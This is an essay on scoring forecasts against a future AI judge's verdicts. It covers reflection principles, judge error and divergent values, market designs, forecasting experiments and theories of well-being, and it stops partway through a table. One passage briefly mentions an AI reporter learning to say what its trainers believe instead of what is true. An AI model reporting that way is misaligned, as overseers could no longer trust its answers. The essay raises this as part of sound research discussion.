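In his 1984 paper "Belief and the Will", Bas van Fraassen proposed a rule for deferring to one's own later beliefs. Under this reflection principle, as the encyclopedia article *Bas van Fraassen* states it, a person's present probability for a claim A, supposing that her later probability for A will be r, must also be r. Haim Gaifman later described a similar relation between a person and an expert, and philosophers often call the general rule the expert principle.

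Van Fraassen's original argument was about betting. Suppose the forecaster gives the plan a 50 per cent chance of being good but is certain that she will give it 70 per cent tomorrow. Today she would accept 50p for a ticket that pays £1 if the plan is good, and tomorrow she would pay 70p to buy it back. She would lose 20p whether or not the plan was good, and she could have known this in advance.

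*Reflections on Reflection* (1994) nevertheless calls the principle counterintuitive. Many of the principle's critics used examples like Ulysses, who could foresee that the sirens' song would impair his judgment. Expecting to be certain tomorrow that the rocks are harmless gives him no reason to believe today that they are. Van Fraassen (1995) replied to these critics with an argument that does not depend on betting.

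One way to handle such cases is to limit the principle to changes for the better. In *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle*, Spohn takes van Fraassen's rule to be about learning and other favourable changes, and adds a separate, backward-looking rule for forgetting and other unfavourable ones. Someone who expects to forget part of her evidence shouldn't treat her later opinion as an improvement on her present one.

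A future judge could have the same trouble, because it may reason far better than the ministry's staff but lack evidence they have now, such as what farmers told inspectors in conversation. Adam Elga's version of the principle allows for this. Someone who fully trusts an adviser's judgment should believe what she expects the adviser would believe if he also had her extra evidence. The organisers could make the simpler rule safer by keeping the ministry's records and the forecasters' reasons for the judge to read.

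The forecaster also has to be confident that the judge is answering honestly and that nobody has tampered with it. The judge's intelligence alone isn't enough reason to defer to it, just as the novice couldn't infer that Deep Blue would win without knowing that it was trying to win.

### When the judge makes mistakes

Even a very capable judge can get some questions wrong. For example, to say whether a plan saved lives, it has to estimate how many people would have died without the plan. If nobody took the measurements needed for that estimate, better reasoning can't recover them.

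Suppose the organisers ask for a simple yes or no, and the judge is right with probability a, whichever answer is true. A forecaster with credence q that the true answer is yes should report the chance that the judge will say yes, which is

qa + (1 − q)(1 − a).

The first part covers cases where the answer is yes and the judge is right, and the second covers cases where the answer is no and the judge is wrong. The table shows the result for a forecaster whose credence is 0.8. Its last column shows how much an improvement in her beliefs reduces her expected penalty, relative to the reduction under an infallible judge.

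| Chance that the judge is right | Best forecast | Reward for better beliefs |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.80 | 100% |
| 0.95 | 0.77 | 81% |
| 0.80 | 0.68 | 36% |
| 0.60 | 0.56 | 4% |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0% |

A judge who is right 95 per cent of the time does little harm. But if the judge is right only 60 per cent of the time, a forecaster who strongly believes that the plan is good has to report a probability close to 50 per cent. Her reward for doing research falls to a twenty-fifth of what it would be with a perfect judge, because the judge's mistakes erase most of the difference in score between good and bad forecasts.

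A minister who knew the judge's reliability could recover the forecaster's belief by reversing the formula. If the judge was right 60 per cent of the time, a forecast of 0.56 would mean the forecaster's belief was 0.8. But if the minister mistakenly thought the judge was right 65 per cent of the time, she would get 0.7. When the judge is unreliable, small mistakes about its reliability lead to large mistakes about what the forecaster thinks.

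Asking the judge for a yes-or-no verdict can distort forecasts even if its probabilities are sound. Suppose everyone knows that the judge will be 80 per cent confident that the plan was good. It will then answer yes, so forecasters will score best by reporting 100 per cent, although nobody is that sure. The organisers can avoid this by using the judge's probability as the verdict.

### A judge with another reading or other values

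In the table, the judge's mistakes are random, but a judge that interprets the question differently from the people who asked it will be wrong, by their standards, in the same direction every time.

The ministry asked whether its plan was good, and had mostly present patients in mind. The forecaster gives this an 80 per cent chance. She also thinks there is a 30 per cent chance that the judge will care much more about the patients who may need the last-resort antibiotic in sixty years. On that reading, she gives the plan only a 20 per cent chance of being good. For simplicity, suppose that the judge will be right about the facts. Her best forecast is then

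0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.62.

The minister sees only the 0.62. It might come from a forecaster who has moderate doubts about whether the plan will work, or from one who is more optimistic but expects the judge to have other priorities.

A forecaster who ignored the judge's priorities and reported 0.8 would have an expected penalty 0.032 higher. Over many such questions, her record would be worse than that of a colleague who had the same opinion of the plans but also predicted how the judge would read the questions. People who used these records to decide whom to trust would trust the colleague. ARC's reporter could learn to say what people would believe about the diamond for much the same reason, since the people training it had only their own answers to check it against.

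The scores wouldn't reveal that this had happened, because they only measure how closely forecasts match the verdict, whether or not the verdict is right. If the judge had alien values and rated plans by how much they helped bacteria, the forecasters who best predicted those ratings would get the best scores.

It can be useful for a forecaster to predict that the judge will read a question differently. The judge may care more about future patients because it has noticed a good reason to, in which case the forecast would help the minister. But it may also care more about them because of a quirk in its training, and then the forecast would mislead her. The forecast is 0.62 in both cases, and what she should make of it depends on whether she would defer to the judge about values as well as facts.

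The organisers could write the intended reading into the question, for instance by saying how to weigh the lives of present and future patients. This gives the judge less freedom, but it brings back some of the work that Gooen hoped to postpone and stops the judge from correcting a mistaken view about what patients are owed. The organisers could also include questions whose answers they know but the judge does not. These would expose a judge that was bad at establishing facts, but not one that established facts well and had strange values. They might also choose a judge who is not too much more capable than the people asking.

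The organisers could also ask for a separate forecast on each reading. This would take human forecasters a long time, but Gooen points out that people can give an AI forecaster a changed premise and ask for its new probability. The minister could then see 0.8 for present patients and 0.2 for future ones, and decide for herself how much weight to give each. To score both forecasts, the organisers would need the judge to rule on both readings and to stick to each reading when ruling on it.

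Gooen thought forecasters' expectations of the evaluations mattered more than how the evaluations would actually happen. Forecasters who expect a fair and competent judge have a reason to work carefully, even if the judge never gives a verdict. But if they expect a strange judge, their forecasts will become less useful, even if the judge turns out to be sensible. One reader disagreed, arguing that forecasters also need feedback from real results to become good.

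### Whether forecasters would make the effort

Much of the debate under Gooen's post was about incentives. One commenter argued that if a question might never be settled, the chance of that acts roughly like a tax, at the same rate, on efforts to improve predictions. If there were only a 20 per cent chance of a payout, a week's research that would raise a forecaster's prize by £5,000 would be worth £1,000 to her. She would do only research that offered at least five times her usual rate of pay.

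Gooen replied that it matters why a question isn't settled. He imagined an investor who learns that there is a 50 per cent chance that everyone will die in a week, and who is offered an investment that costs $50 and pays $70 in two weeks. On a simple calculation, she should expect to lose $15. (Gooen wrote $5, but half of 70 is 35.) But if she wasn't going to spend the $50 this week anyway, she would lose nothing she could have used if she died, and would gain $20 if she lived, so she should take the offer.

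This is a good answer for money that would otherwise sit in the bank, but not for work. A forecaster who spends the week studying antibiotic resistance gives up that week whether or not she survives to collect the prize. Gooen acknowledged this possible objection. The answer also doesn't help if people survive but AGI arrives after the deadline, or if a court decides that the old contracts no longer apply. The forecaster then gets no prize, although she could have used the money.

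Another reader doubted that prizes would matter even if the organisers paid them, because nobody could spend the money if AI had killed everyone. If AGI made everyone rich, a small sum might be enough to live on for an extremely long time, or nobody might need money at all. Gooen expected money to remain quite valuable, because people would still care about their share of the total. Someone who owned a millionth of all human resources might be able to claim a millionth of everything that AGI produced. He added that not everyone had to agree, because people who expected money to keep its value could buy the claims of those who didn't.

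Such doubts can also distort the forecasts themselves. Someone who collects a prize only if the organisers settle the question will report how likely the answer is in the futures where they do. Suppose the question is whether the arrival of AGI will go well for people, and she thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that it will. She expects the organisers to settle the question in nine out of ten futures where it goes well and in one out of ten where it goes badly. Her best report is

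(0.6 × 0.9) / (0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 0.1) = 0.93.

A minister who took 93 per cent at face value would be badly misled. The distortion would be much smaller for the ministry's antibiotic plan, because the plan's success probably has little to do with whether contracts survive. A similar distortion arises in a market where every question gets settled, if traders value their winnings more when the answer is yes than when it is no.

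The long wait also makes it harder to attract forecasters and help them improve. Most people prefer bets that pay quickly. A former professional gambler reports that bettors usually stake about ten times as much on one of a team's ordinary games as on how many games it will win all season. A commenter added that forecasters usually get better through repeated feedback, and that organisers use results to find the best ones and give them more influence. If every verdict comes at once, after AGI, nobody can learn from the results in time.

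Gooen thought delay and uncertain payment were more serious problems for prediction markets than for tournaments. Sponsors could subsidise a tournament heavily, and the prize money could be in shares rather than cash that loses value. He also noted that superforecasters, people with exceptional forecasting records, had done better than prediction markets without having to bet, in groups he believed had fewer than twenty members. But those forecasters had earned their reputations on questions that could be settled fairly soon. The commenter replied that any system that rewards people for hard work has the same problems.

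Gooen and the commenter disagreed less than their exchange suggests. Gooen put the chance that people would consider the system useful in ten years at 2 per cent, and thought that in that case it would be worth between $10,000 and $20 million. The commenter gave it less than a 4 per cent chance of being worth over $1 million more than simply paying some smart people for their best opinions. Gooen's figures also imply a chance of less than 4 per cent. Gooen still thought the idea was worth trying, while the commenter doubted that it would attract even half a dozen serious participants.

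The 2025 version avoids some of these difficulties because AI systems make the forecasts. In another post, Gooen pointed out that AI forecasters don't need prizes once they have been trained. They still need questions with known answers to learn from, and people need such questions to test the forecasters. Organisers can get these answers from today's judges, as several experiments have done, but they can't be sure that a forecaster that predicts these judges well will also predict a far more capable one.

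### Chained markets

One commenter suggested a series of yearly markets so that traders would never wait more than a year for a payout. Each year, traders would bet on the following year's market price, and in the last market, a year before AGI, they would bet on the judge's verdict.

Another commenter objected that the markets could agree with one another and still all be wrong. Suppose a share will eventually pay £1 multiplied by the judge's probability, and careful analysis shows it is worth about 80p. The price is 40p, and everybody expects it to still be 40p next year. A trader who has done the analysis can buy at 40p, but in a year she will get only 40p back. To profit from being right, she has to keep buying into each new market until the verdict, and the chain was supposed to remove that wait.

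The commenter who had suggested the chain replied that the trader might still profit if the price moved gradually towards the truth. If it went from 10p to 20p, 30p and then 40p in successive years, a trader who bought in the first year would double her money within a year. She could also wait and buy in the last year. But if she buys in the first year, she has to be right about the plan and also predict that other traders will come to agree with her.

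Nobody knows when AGI will arrive, so traders can't tell which market is the last until it is too late. If everyone knew, the chain might correct itself. Traders in the last market would be only a year from the verdict, so they would bid the price up to nearly 80p. Traders a year earlier would foresee this and bid up their own price, and so on back to the present.

A possible repair is for each year's market to settle on the verdict if AGI has arrived, and otherwise on the next market's price. If there is a 20 per cent chance of AGI within the year, a trader who buys at 40p can expect

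0.2 × 80p + 0.8 × 40p = 48p,

a return of 20 per cent even if no other trader ever changes his mind. If the chance is 2 per cent, the expected return is only 2 per cent, and she might do better with a savings account. The chain would therefore correct mistakes fastest when people expected AGI soon, which is also when it would be least needed.

Some researchers have designed markets that need no verdict. The simplest kind pays traders according to the market's own final price, and *Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) describes it as a bubble without a fundamental value. One market that ended up paying this way was on whether scientific studies would replicate, meaning that other researchers would repeat them and get the same result. The replications took much longer than planned, so the organisers paid traders according to the final prices, which turned out to have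 predicted 75 per cent of the outcomes correctly. But the traders had believed that the replications would determine their payouts, so the case doesn't show how they would have traded if they had expected to be paid according to the final prices.

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, propose a more careful design. Participants report their probabilities one after another, and after each report there is some chance that the market closes. The organisers then score all but a few of the participants against the last report. If that report is r, someone who reported p receives

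r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p),

up to a constant. This is the logarithmic score with a later participant's probability in place of the outcome, and as with squared error, the best report is the expected value of r. The design relies on the last participant having more information than the earlier ones, which makes that participant a reasonable stand-in for the truth.

The design therefore works only for questions on which people expect later participants to know more. It would be pointless to ask how many angels can dance on the head of a pin, because nobody expects to learn anything about that. The design is better suited to asking whether the ministry's plan is good, because later participants will have seen several years of infection figures. But they will know little more than today's participants about how to weigh present patients against future ones, unless people have made progress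 on that question by then.

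## What experiments on forecasting judgments have shown

No one has tested forecasts against the judgments of a judge far more capable than the forecasters. In the experiments so far, the judge has been a researcher, a panel of skilled forecasters or a current AI system. These experiments show whether people can forecast judgments at all. In one of them, the forecasters were clearly weaker than the panel whose answers they predicted.

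### Forecasting many items and judging a few

Suppose the ministry receives 100 proposals for reducing infections in hospitals. Its expert panel needs 40 hours to rate one properly, so rating them all would take 4,000 hours. Instead, five forecasters each spend an hour on every proposal and predict the panel's rating. The panel then rates only ten proposals, drawn at random, and the ministry scores the forecasters against those ratings. This takes 500 hours of forecasting and 400 of judging, less than a quarter of the time needed to rate every proposal. For the other 90 proposals, the ministry uses the forecasts in place of ratings.

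Gooen calls this arrangement prediction-augmented evaluation. The forecasters have a reason to work on every proposal because they don't know which ones the panel will draw. But each proposal has a one in ten chance of being drawn, so the ministry has to offer prizes ten times as large. The random draw also lets the ministry roughly estimate the forecasters' errors on the proposals nobody rated. If the panel instead picked the proposals whose forecasts looked most doubtful, it might catch more mistakes, but forecasters would neglect the proposals they didn't expect it to pick.

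The ministry also has to divide its money between forecasters and judges. Gooen argues in *Prediction evaluations may be best when minimally novel* that it can spend fairly little on the judges. Suppose the forecasters write down everything they have found out about a proposal, and this information justifies a rating of 60. A judge who only reads their notes will rate it 60. If she does more research, she might end up at 90 or 30, but her possible ratings will average 60 if the forecast was well calibrated. The forecasters should therefore report 60 in either case. Her extra research raises their expected squared error from 0 to 900, so their scores depend more on luck. Gooen concludes that a judge needs only about as much information as the forecasters had, and that her job could be to check that their forecasts were reasonably calibrated.

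He admits that organisers can't assume calibration. If all the forecasters relied on the same faulty study, a judge of similar ability who reads only their notes will probably repeat their mistake. Organisers therefore need at least a few judgments based on independent research. A far more capable judge might spot the fault from the notes alone, so the argument works better for Gooen's AGI than for a human panel.

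### The amplification experiment

Gooen tried the method in 2019 with Jacob Lagerros and Elizabeth Van Nostrand, a researcher known for checking the claims in non-fiction books. According to *[Part 2] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting*, Van Nostrand chose ten claims from *The Unbound Prometheus*, a history of the Industrial Revolution. One was that Britain's legal climate before industrialisation was more favourable to industry than continental Europe's. She spent three minutes on each claim and recorded a first estimate. Then 19 forecasters, recruited through a mailing list for people interested in forecasting, predicted what she would conclude after about 45 minutes of research. They gave probability distributions over her final confidence in each claim, which could be anywhere from 0 to 100 per cent.

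Van Nostrand drew eight claims at random and spent six hours on them. She could read the sources and arguments the forecasters had found, but not their probabilities or general opinions, which the organisers had removed. After reaching her verdicts, she saw the forecasts and was free to change her mind, but she didn't.

The organisers used a logarithmic score on which zero is perfect. The forecasters' average prediction scored about −0.5, roughly the score for giving a 70 per cent chance to an event that then happened. Van Nostrand's own three-minute estimates scored about −4, roughly the score for giving such an event a 5 per cent chance. A second group of forecasters, hired through an online platform for small paid tasks, also scored about −4.

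These forecasts cost about 20 per cent more per question than asking Van Nostrand directly, even without counting the organisers' time. *[Part 1] Amplifying generalist research via forecasting* reports that spending on the forecasters produced about 72 per cent as much benefit per unit of resources as spending on her. These figures imply that the forecasters reduced uncertainty about 86 per cent as much as she did. The calculation treats her verdict as the truth, so a forecaster who was right when she was wrong gets no credit. In the ministry's example, forecasting saves time because a forecast takes five hours and a judgment takes 40. Van Nostrand needed only about 45 minutes per claim, so forecasting could save little time.

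A smaller group might have been more efficient, because most of the improvement came from the first two predictions on each question. But the first person to answer was often one of the best forecasters, so two people chosen at random might not have done as well.

The organisers described the project as an exploration rather than a rigorous experiment. They added the online workers only after the main experiment. These workers put in less effort and didn't know who would judge the claims, so their poor results may not reflect lower ability. With so few questions, even the difference between the groups is uncertain, and their 95 per cent confidence intervals overlapped for most of the experiment. In two earlier trials, with about a tenth of the forecasting effort, forecasters had predicted Van Nostrand's verdicts poorly.

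The organisers also worried that the forecasters had influenced the verdicts they were predicting, since Van Nostrand read their sources before she decided. Forecasters could influence a future judge in the same way if she reads their notes, as Gooen recommends. A commenter also pointed out that a forecaster who thinks the judge is biased earns nothing by saying so. The organisers suggested asking forecasters for their own opinions as well as their predictions of the judge's. A forecaster who predicts a judge accurately but disagrees with her probably understands the judge's reasoning and may know something the judge doesn't.

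The experiment shows that interested amateurs can probably predict a careful researcher's conclusions on factual questions. But Van Nostrand was not far more capable than the amateurs, and they could learn how she reasoned by reading her published assessments of other books, which nobody can do with a future AGI.

### Reciprocal scoring

Some researchers have tried to reward good forecasts without any judge. In reciprocal scoring, organisers divide skilled forecasters into two separate groups, and each forecaster tries to predict the other group's median forecast. A forecaster who expects the other group to work hard and be unbiased will usually do best by giving her own best estimate of the truth.

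But forecasters can also agree without doing any work. Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*, imagine asking three people how many deaths pandemics will cause in the next century, with a prize if their answers match. They could all say zero, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after careful modelling. In each case, nobody could gain by changing only her own answer. Karger and colleagues argue that forecasters won't settle on the low-effort answers if everyone knows that at least one forecaster always works hard, and everyone expects careful research to lead to the same answer.

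In June 2021, they tested the method on 1,284 people recruited online, who forecast ten quantities for the end of the month, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. One group could win prizes for forecasts close to the actual figures, another for forecasts close to those of a panel of superforecasters, and a third by lottery. The table gives each group's median error relative to the lottery group's average, in standard deviations, so lower figures are better.

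| Group | Prizes for | Median error |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | Nothing (random draw) | −0.34 |
| Ordinary scoring | Closeness to the actual figures | −0.53 |
| Reciprocal scoring | Closeness to the superforecasters | −0.52 |
| 17 superforecasters | Closeness to the actual figures | −0.87 |

People who predicted the superforecasters' forecasts were about as accurate as people who predicted the events themselves. On a second measure, which also accounted for how uncertain people said they were, those predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse.

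This experiment is closer to Gooen's proposal than Van Nostrand's was, because the superforecasters were much better than the people predicting them. It suggests that a prize for matching a more capable judge can make people work as carefully as a prize for matching the facts. But superforecasters understand a question about something like an oil price the same way other people do, so nobody had to guess how the panel would interpret a question or what it would value.

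Karger and colleagues then used reciprocal scoring on questions that nobody could settle directly. In the summer of 2020, two teams of about a dozen accurate forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of COVID-19 that year, and how many would die under each of 13 policies. The teams did not communicate, but their rankings of the policies by lives saved were very similar, with a correlation of 0.83 (1 would mean identical rankings). The forecasters expected a combination of compulsory masks, free masks and a three-week stay-at-home order to save the most lives, preventing more than 40,000 deaths in 2020.

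They were much worse at predicting total deaths. Their median forecast for 2020, without any new policy, was 280,000, but the official figure was almost 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000, but the country had recorded nearly 317,000 by the end of September. Reciprocal scoring could not have penalised a mistake that both teams made. The teams had no contact with each other, but they could read the same news and epidemiological models, so they were less independent than they look. Goldman's warning about experts who agree because they share a source applies here.

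Forecasters could underestimate total deaths and still know which measures work best, so these errors don't show that their ranking of policies was wrong. Later studies partly support the ranking. They agree, for example, that banning only large gatherings did little, but several found weak evidence for stay-at-home orders, which the forecasters had rated the most effective single policy. Karger and colleagues point out that many of the orders and recommendations issued in the United States were less strict than the order they had asked forecasters about.

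In an anonymous survey completed by 19 of their participants, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than what they believed, though the average difference was small. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest using the method for long-range scenarios and for judging how insightful explanations are. A shared mistake on such questions could go unnoticed for decades.

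### Self-resolving markets

Srinivasan and colleagues designed a self-resolving market in which participants also predict someone else's forecast, the final report before the market closes. They can see all the earlier reports. Each scored participant receives her score minus the previous participant's, so she earns nothing by repeating the previous report.

Under a simple version of this rule, participants would have a reason to exaggerate. The score is r log p + (1 − r) log(1 − p), where p is a participant's report and r is the last report. It is −0.67 if both reports are 0.6 and −0.06 if both are 0.99, so a participant could gain by misleading later participants into being more certain.

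To prevent this, the organisers score someone only if enough people report after her for their evidence to outweigh her influence, and they pay the last few participants a flat fee. If the organisers want to score about 20 people and pay five a flat fee, they can give the market a 1 in 25 chance of closing after each report. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that each participant then does best by reporting honestly if the others do too. Everyone could still agree to report the same number regardless of the evidence, but then nobody would earn a score-based payment.

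The proof assumes that all participants start with the same beliefs, reason perfectly and receive evidence that is independent once the true answer is fixed. A shared source breaks the last assumption. Suppose ten participants have read the same survey of farms, which justifies odds of 2 to 1 that a plan will work. If each treats the earlier reports as separate evidence, the odds will double ten times and reach 1,024 to 1. If the survey is wrong, the market will reward them for being confident in the wrong answer.

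Srinivasan and colleagues support their design with theorems, and they note that tests of related methods with real people have had mixed results. They suggest that organisers could place trusted people at the end of the sequence. If organisers put a much more capable AI system there instead, the market would work like Gooen's proposal, and the scores would again depend on the AI system's values.

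### Resolving factual questions automatically

Researchers already use AI systems to judge factual questions. Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026), in *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, used language models to write forecasting questions and settle them. The models drafted 14,073 questions about the last months of 2025, based on news articles and company forecasts. Other models then removed duplicates and questions that were trivial, ambiguous or hard to settle, leaving 1,499. In January 2026, three copies of Google's Gemini 3 Pro looked up the answers online. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 gave an additional opinion on the 131 questions where they disagreed.

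To measure the accuracy of this system, an expert forecaster carefully resolved 100 of the questions, chosen at random. She or he disagreed with the system on four. Two of its answers were wrong, and it had answered two questions that it should have cancelled because the necessary data didn't exist. Bosse and colleagues began by treating every possible error rate as equally likely. On that assumption, finding e errors in n questions gives an expected error rate of

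(e + 1) / (n + 2) = 5/102, or about 4.9 per cent.

The system's accuracy was therefore about 95 per cent, but because the sample was so small, the error rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1.6 to 9.8 per cent. Even with AI assistance, the expert needed an average of 13 minutes per question, so resolving all 1,499 would have taken about 325 hours.

Some of the system's mistakes were systematic. The expert thought three of the 100 questions should be cancelled, which suggests that several dozen of the 1,499 should have been, but the system cancelled only five. Gemini 3 Pro tended to accept the first search results it found, and on its own would have cancelled none. The models also had trouble with databases that require filling in a form, and with showing that an obscure event had not happened. Adding more copies of the same model wouldn't correct a tendency the copies all share.

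Bosse and colleagues also had several models forecast the answers. The table gives their Brier scores, where lower is better.

| Forecaster | Brier score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.134 |
| GPT-5 | 0.149 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 0.155 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.165 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.179 |
| Saying 29 per cent every time | 0.207 |

The last row shows what a forecaster would score knowing only that 29 per cent of the answers were yes. The newer and larger models did better. The top three all used the same online research, which GPT-5 had done, so the differences between them come from how they used it. Gemini 3 Pro's score on a sample of 500 questions also improved, from 0.141 to 0.132, when it received research and forecasts on several related sub-questions. Some of this improvement might come from fresher news, since GPT-5 researched the sub-questions two days later. Stronger models have appeared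 since, so the scores are weak evidence of what AI can do now, but they show that an automatic judge can be accurate enough to tell better forecasters from worse ones.

The ministry could not expect 95 per cent accuracy if it asked such a system whether its plan was good. Bosse and colleagues kept only about one candidate question in nine, and each had to look almost certain to be resolvable by an AI system. The questions had precise criteria for a yes, and a person could check each answer in minutes. If an AI evaluator rates the rotation plan 59 and an epidemiologist rates it 75, there is no official figure to check either rating against. Counting their disagreements would not give the evaluator's error rate, because the epidemiologist may be wrong.

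Questions about strategy also depend on what would have happened under another plan. Researchers still disagreed about stay-at-home orders afterwards, partly because they defined the orders differently. Questions of value remain even if everyone agrees about the consequences. Organisers can still check whether a judge is consistent. Van Nostrand spent three more hours on each of two claims and reread her notes on the others a week later, and her verdicts hardly changed. This is good reason to think her verdicts weren't arbitrary, but she could have had the same bias both times.

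### AI against human forecasters

AI systems may soon forecast better than any human. Astral Codex Ten's 2026 blog post *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* argues that the best systems have nearly caught up with the best people. Its main evidence comes from the forecasting website Metaculus, which holds a tournament of about fifty questions each season. In the spring 2026 tournament, people took the first two places and a bot from the company Preseen came third. The post also estimates that by July the best specialised systems would score about 31 points on Metaculus's scale, compared with 36 for its professional forecasters. AI systems had been gaining about 0.9 points a month, and at that rate they would catch up in around six months.

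Hatch replied in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that these claims went well beyond what anyone had measured. He writes for Good Judgment, the company that owns the Superforecaster trademark. The only leaderboard that compares AI systems with its forecasters, ForecastBench, uses human forecasts that are two years old, and the newer AI systems have answered none of the questions those forecasters answered. He says Metaculus's professionals are good but are not Superforecasters, who work in teams and whose forecasts the company combines. He has invited the leading AI companies to a contest in which both sides would answer the same questions at the same time with the same information, but none had accepted when he wrote.

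Both sides have interests at stake. Good Judgment's reputation depends on its human forecasters, although it is also developing AI tools. Some of the most impressive claims for AI come from people who sell it. One founder told the blog's author that his system had turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market in seven months.

In the Metaculus tournament, people and bots answer the same questions, which is one of the things Hatch asks for. But fifty questions are far too few to separate forecasters of similar skill. FutureSearch's *Evaluating AI Forecasting At Scale* estimates that it takes more than a thousand to tell a good forecaster from a great one. Luck clearly mattered in the spring, because partway through the summer tournament only two of the spring's ten best people were in the top ten again, and one of Preseen's bots had fallen to fortieth. Astral Codex Ten concludes that the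 best people and the best bots are "too close to clearly tell apart". That seems right for questions that settle within a few months, but Hatch is also right that nobody has shown that AI can beat a team of superforecasters.

The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, because chance limits how accurate anyone can be. If they are right, a system could be far more capable than people in other ways and still forecast elections only about as well as trained people do.

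One advantage of an AI forecaster for the ministry is its low cost. The blog's author asked FutureSearch's system whether the rate of colds and similar infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system took five minutes, cost $8 and gave a probability of 7 per cent. At that price, forecasts for all 100 of the ministry's proposals would cost $800 and replace 500 hours of work. Preseen's system gave 8.8 per cent, and a human superforecaster gave between 5 and 10 per cent. But all three forecasts could be wrong for the same reason, and nobody can check them until 2040.

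An AI forecaster close in ability to the judge might also predict the judge's verdicts better than people could. It could follow more of the judge's reasoning, and if developers had trained the two in similar ways, it might share many of the judge's assumptions. But it could then score well by sharing the judge's mistakes. In the experiment by Bosse and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro was the best forecaster and also settled most of the questions, so its score would have benefited if it misread a question the same way both times. Mistakes were probably too rare to explain most of its lead, but they could matter much more on questions about values, where nobody can count them. The ministry could reduce this risk by using forecasters and judges from different developers, though these could still share some mistakes.

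Researchers could test larger gaps in capability with existing models. They could ask language models from 2023, 2024 and 2025 to predict how a 2026 model will rate a set of policy plans. If the older models' predictions were much worse, that would suggest how quickly forecasts become less useful as the judge becomes more capable. The researchers would also need to judge the 2026 model's ratings themselves to find out whether the older models had failed to foresee better reasoning or only different tastes.

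## Why a fully informed version of oneself may lose its authority

A minister who distrusts an AI system's values might prefer a judge who started with her own values. She could try to predict what she would think if she had all the facts and years to consider them. Philosophers have written about such a judge since the nineteenth century, usually to work out what makes something good for a person.

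Suppose a thirsty woman wants to drink from a glass and doesn't know it is poisoned. *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (Loeb, 1995) discusses a case of this kind. If getting what she wants were always good for her, drinking the poison would be good for her. But she would stop wanting it if she knew what was in the glass, so it seems better to say that what is good for her depends on what she would want if she were informed.

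A philosopher could also avoid the problem by ignoring what a person wants and listing things that are good for everyone, such as health and friendship. Subjectivists about well-being reject such lists because a person might never care about something on the list, and then it would be odd to say that it made her life go better for her. They hold that the right sort of desire for something makes it good for her, and isn't just a sign that it is.

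Subjectivists then have to say which desires are the right sort, and Noggle (1999), in *Integrity, the Self, and Desire-Based Accounts of the Good*, shows how hard it is to stop correcting desires once they start. Cathy doesn't want a cat, but only because she wrongly believes she is allergic. Dave is lonely and would love a cat, but he has never thought of getting one. Someone else doesn't want to go to the opera because he has never heard any, and another person would enjoy being a comedian if she weren't so shy. Correcting all these cases means removing false beliefs, then adding information, then experience, and finally changing the person's character. Each step looks about as reasonable as the one before, but the last leads to an almost godlike observer who has considered every life from the point of view of every person she might become.

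### Sidgwick, Brandt and Railton

According to a full-information account, what is good for a person is what a fully informed version of her would want for her. *Subjectivism and Idealization* (Sobel, 2009) quotes an early version from Henry Sidgwick's *The Methods of Ethics*. Sidgwick wrote that if we explain "good" in terms of desire, we should ask what someone would desire if she had "a perfect forecast, emotional as well as intellectual" of getting it. Someone deciding whether to have children would therefore need to know what being a parent would feel like, as well as the facts about it.

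In 1979 the philosopher Richard Brandt described a way to test a person's desires, in which she repeatedly goes over the relevant facts, as vividly as possible and at moments when they could affect what she wants. He called this cognitive psychotherapy, although it relies only on facts and logic, and he counted a desire as rational if it would survive the process. Velleman (1988), in *Brandt's Definition of "Good"*, repeats Brandt's example of a Harvard professor with a job offer from Los Angeles, whom Brandt advises to ask himself whether he would prefer the new job after cognitive psychotherapy.

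Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, distinguishes more sharply between the person and his adviser. Take an actual person, A, and give him complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, unlimited powers of thought and imagination, and perfect skill at choosing means to his ends. The result is A+, the idealised adviser. Then, roughly,

x is good for A if and only if A+ would want A to seek x, were A+ to find himself in A's circumstances.

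Railton's example is Lonnie, a traveller who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie doesn't realise that he is dehydrated and that milk would make him worse. Lonnie-Plus, the fully informed version of Lonnie, knows this. He also knows how little Lonnie would enjoy drinking clear liquids and how quickly they would help, so he would want Lonnie to drink them.

Railton asks what A+ would want for A because A+ may want something quite different for himself. For example, A+ does not want to learn more, since he already knows everything relevant, but A may badly need to learn. An account based on what A+ wants for himself would imply that learning does A no good. Philosophers call this mistake the conditional fallacy, which is explaining something about a person by what would be true under conditions that would change the thing being explained. *Can Railton Avoid the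 Conditional Fallacy?* (2007) presents Railton's wording as an attempt to avoid the fallacy.

### Whether one mind could know every life

Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argues that the approach is unworkable. To rank all the lives open to a person, the adviser has to know what each would be like to live. Sobel thinks descriptions aren't enough, because some things can be learned only by experience. But nobody could have all the experiences, since some depend on not having had others. He later gives the example of a first kiss. A person might have had her first kiss with any of several people, and each would have been different. Once the adviser has tried a few, she can't experience the next one as a first kiss.

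The same is true of some whole lives. A woman who has never left her village may be content partly because she has known nothing else. An adviser who remembers living in Paris can move to the village, but can't find out what it is like to be her.

If the adviser lived the possible lives one after another, her memories of the earlier ones would alter the later ones. Amnesia might prevent this, if she forgot each life before starting the next and got all her memories back at the end. But she would then remember thousands of lives, and might no longer be able to feel why the village had been enough for her. She could try to look at the lives again as each person she had been, but those people might disagree. Suppose she has been a villager, a scholar and an explorer, and that they rank the three lives as follows.

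| Point of view | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Villager | Village | Scholarship | Exploring |
| Scholar | Scholarship | Exploring | Village |
| Explorer | Exploring | Village | Scholarship |

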